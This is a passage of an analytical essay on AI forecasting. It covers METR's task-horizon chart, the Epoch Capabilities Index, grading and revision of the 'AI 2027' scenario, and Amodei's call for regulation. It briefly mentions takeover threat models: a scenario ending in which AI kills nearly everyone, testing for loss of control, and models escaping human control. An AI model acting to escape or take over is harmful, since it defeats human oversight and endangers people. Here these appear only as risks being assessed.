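Whether the gap is growing matters more to a forecaster than its size. If the gap stayed at 40-fold, which is 5.3 doublings of 3.6 months each, performance in real work would trail the tests by about 19 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than projected. If that continues, no fixed delay will correct the forecasts. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish this trend, but if confirmed, it would weaken arguments based on METR's chart more than any other evidence.

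### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to avoid relying on one set of tasks. The index uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which gives each model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score. A model's expected result on a benchmark depends on the difference between the two. Models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' results link their tests.

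The best score rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, a change that roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview, in September 2024, so reasoning models cannot explain the first months of faster growth unless the growth actually sped up a little later than the fitted date of April.

A second acceleration may have followed. Anthropic's models improved on the index about twice as fast after October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR attributed most of the change to AI doing research work, and observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted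 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it.

Unlike an hour of human work on METR's chart, a point on the index has no meaning outside the test. The scale comes from the statistical model, so a steeper line shows faster progress only if a point near the top represents as much improvement as one lower down.

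### "AI 2027" and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI automates programming early in 2027, then automates AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. In one of the two endings, AI kills nearly everyone. The scenario drew on METR's trend and assumed that the doublings would keep getting faster, so that by 2027 models could do software tasks that take a person years.

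AI 2027 included predictions for 2025, which its writers graded early in 2026. Measured quantities such as benchmark scores, compute and revenue had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. That figure gives each category equal weight. The writers preferred it to the median of the individual predictions, which was 84 per cent, because seven of the 15 concerned compute. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. For example, coding agents had become widely used, as predicted, while agents that order food or book trips had not. The writers had been wrong to expect one company to lead by three to nine months, since the leading American companies were within about two months of one another.

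The graders then used the 65 per cent figure to correct the scenario's dates. In the scenario, AI advances from automated programming to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff delayed this by up to another year. The graders' own forecasts had also moved later during 2025.

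In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reversed direction and moved their forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers, including the best, than lose the AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given only a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029.

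METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason. If progress has doubled in speed and AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the change, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times faster (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). That put the acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Several methods then gave similar dates:

- Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives July to September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures for how many research tasks it has automated gives late 2027.
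- Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.
- The group's full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

Most of these methods rely on a few months of data from one company, some of it self-reported, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The group's model had also put the probability of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4 per cent, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why it was wrong. The forecasts moved more than a year earlier because of one report, and they could move back as easily.

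They conclude that a pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, is "incredibly urgent". The new date adds to the urgency, but the conclusion relies more on their claim that companies are not on track to make such a system safe. Someone who accepted that claim would have little reason to delay a pause even if they still expected the superhuman researcher in 2029, while the 2027 date alone might not persuade someone who rejected it that a pause was needed.

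### Amodei's exponential

In June 2026 Amodei called for binding regulation of AI in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Eight years earlier he had helped write OpenAI's analysis of growth in training compute, but the exponential in his new title is growth in "general cognitive capabilities", which he says scaling laws predict as computing power increases. He gives no doubling time for this growth. As evidence of its speed, he points out that four years earlier AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code at the leading AI developers.

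Amodei writes that "powerful AI" is likely if the scaling laws continue for another year or two. He uses the term to cover two relationships, one between capability and compute and one between capability and time. Published scaling laws establish neither in the form he needs, because they relate compute to a model's error in predicting text, not to its abilities, and they contain no dates. His claim therefore assumes that compute will keep growing and that better prediction will keep producing new abilities. METR's chart would have been better support for a claim about time.

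Much of his case for regulation does not depend on the exponential trend. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 the risks were too uncertain for detailed rules, so Anthropic supported laws that only required companies to disclose their safety practices. He changed his mind after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed that AI could threaten computer security on a national scale. He now wants independent experts to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the others worse. The government could block models that fail. Aircraft regulation works in much the same way, and the case for it does not depend on a growth trend either.

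Congress can take several years to pass a law, and Amodei expects exponential progress to change AI beyond recognition in that time. If progress were slow, lawmakers could wait and respond to each danger as it appeared.

### What level is dangerous?

Advocates can now defend more of the argument than OpenAI could in 2018. The evidence that AI has become much more capable no longer depends on any assumption about compute. The last system to set a record on OpenAI's chart played Go, and readers had to imagine what a thousand times more compute would produce. METR's chart covers work that companies pay for. Its original extrapolation proved too slow, while OpenAI's was far too fast.

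But the chart does not show how long a task a model must be able to complete before it becomes dangerous. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as their target partly because new employees start to be useful at about that point, and wrote only that they could not rule out catastrophic harm from such a system. Another forecaster might choose a working year of 2,000 hours. If task length doubled every 3.6 months from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours, models would reach a month in spring 2027 and a year in spring 2028. Fast growth makes the choice of threshold matter less for the date, as it did for Kurzweil's estimates of the brain. But it is not evidence that either threshold is right, or that a model that passes it on software tasks could also make a weapon or escape human control.

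METR added Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, on the same day that it warned readers not to trust measurements above 16 hours. People learned that the model was dangerous from what it could do to computer systems, and the trend line had not shown in advance at what level that danger would begin.
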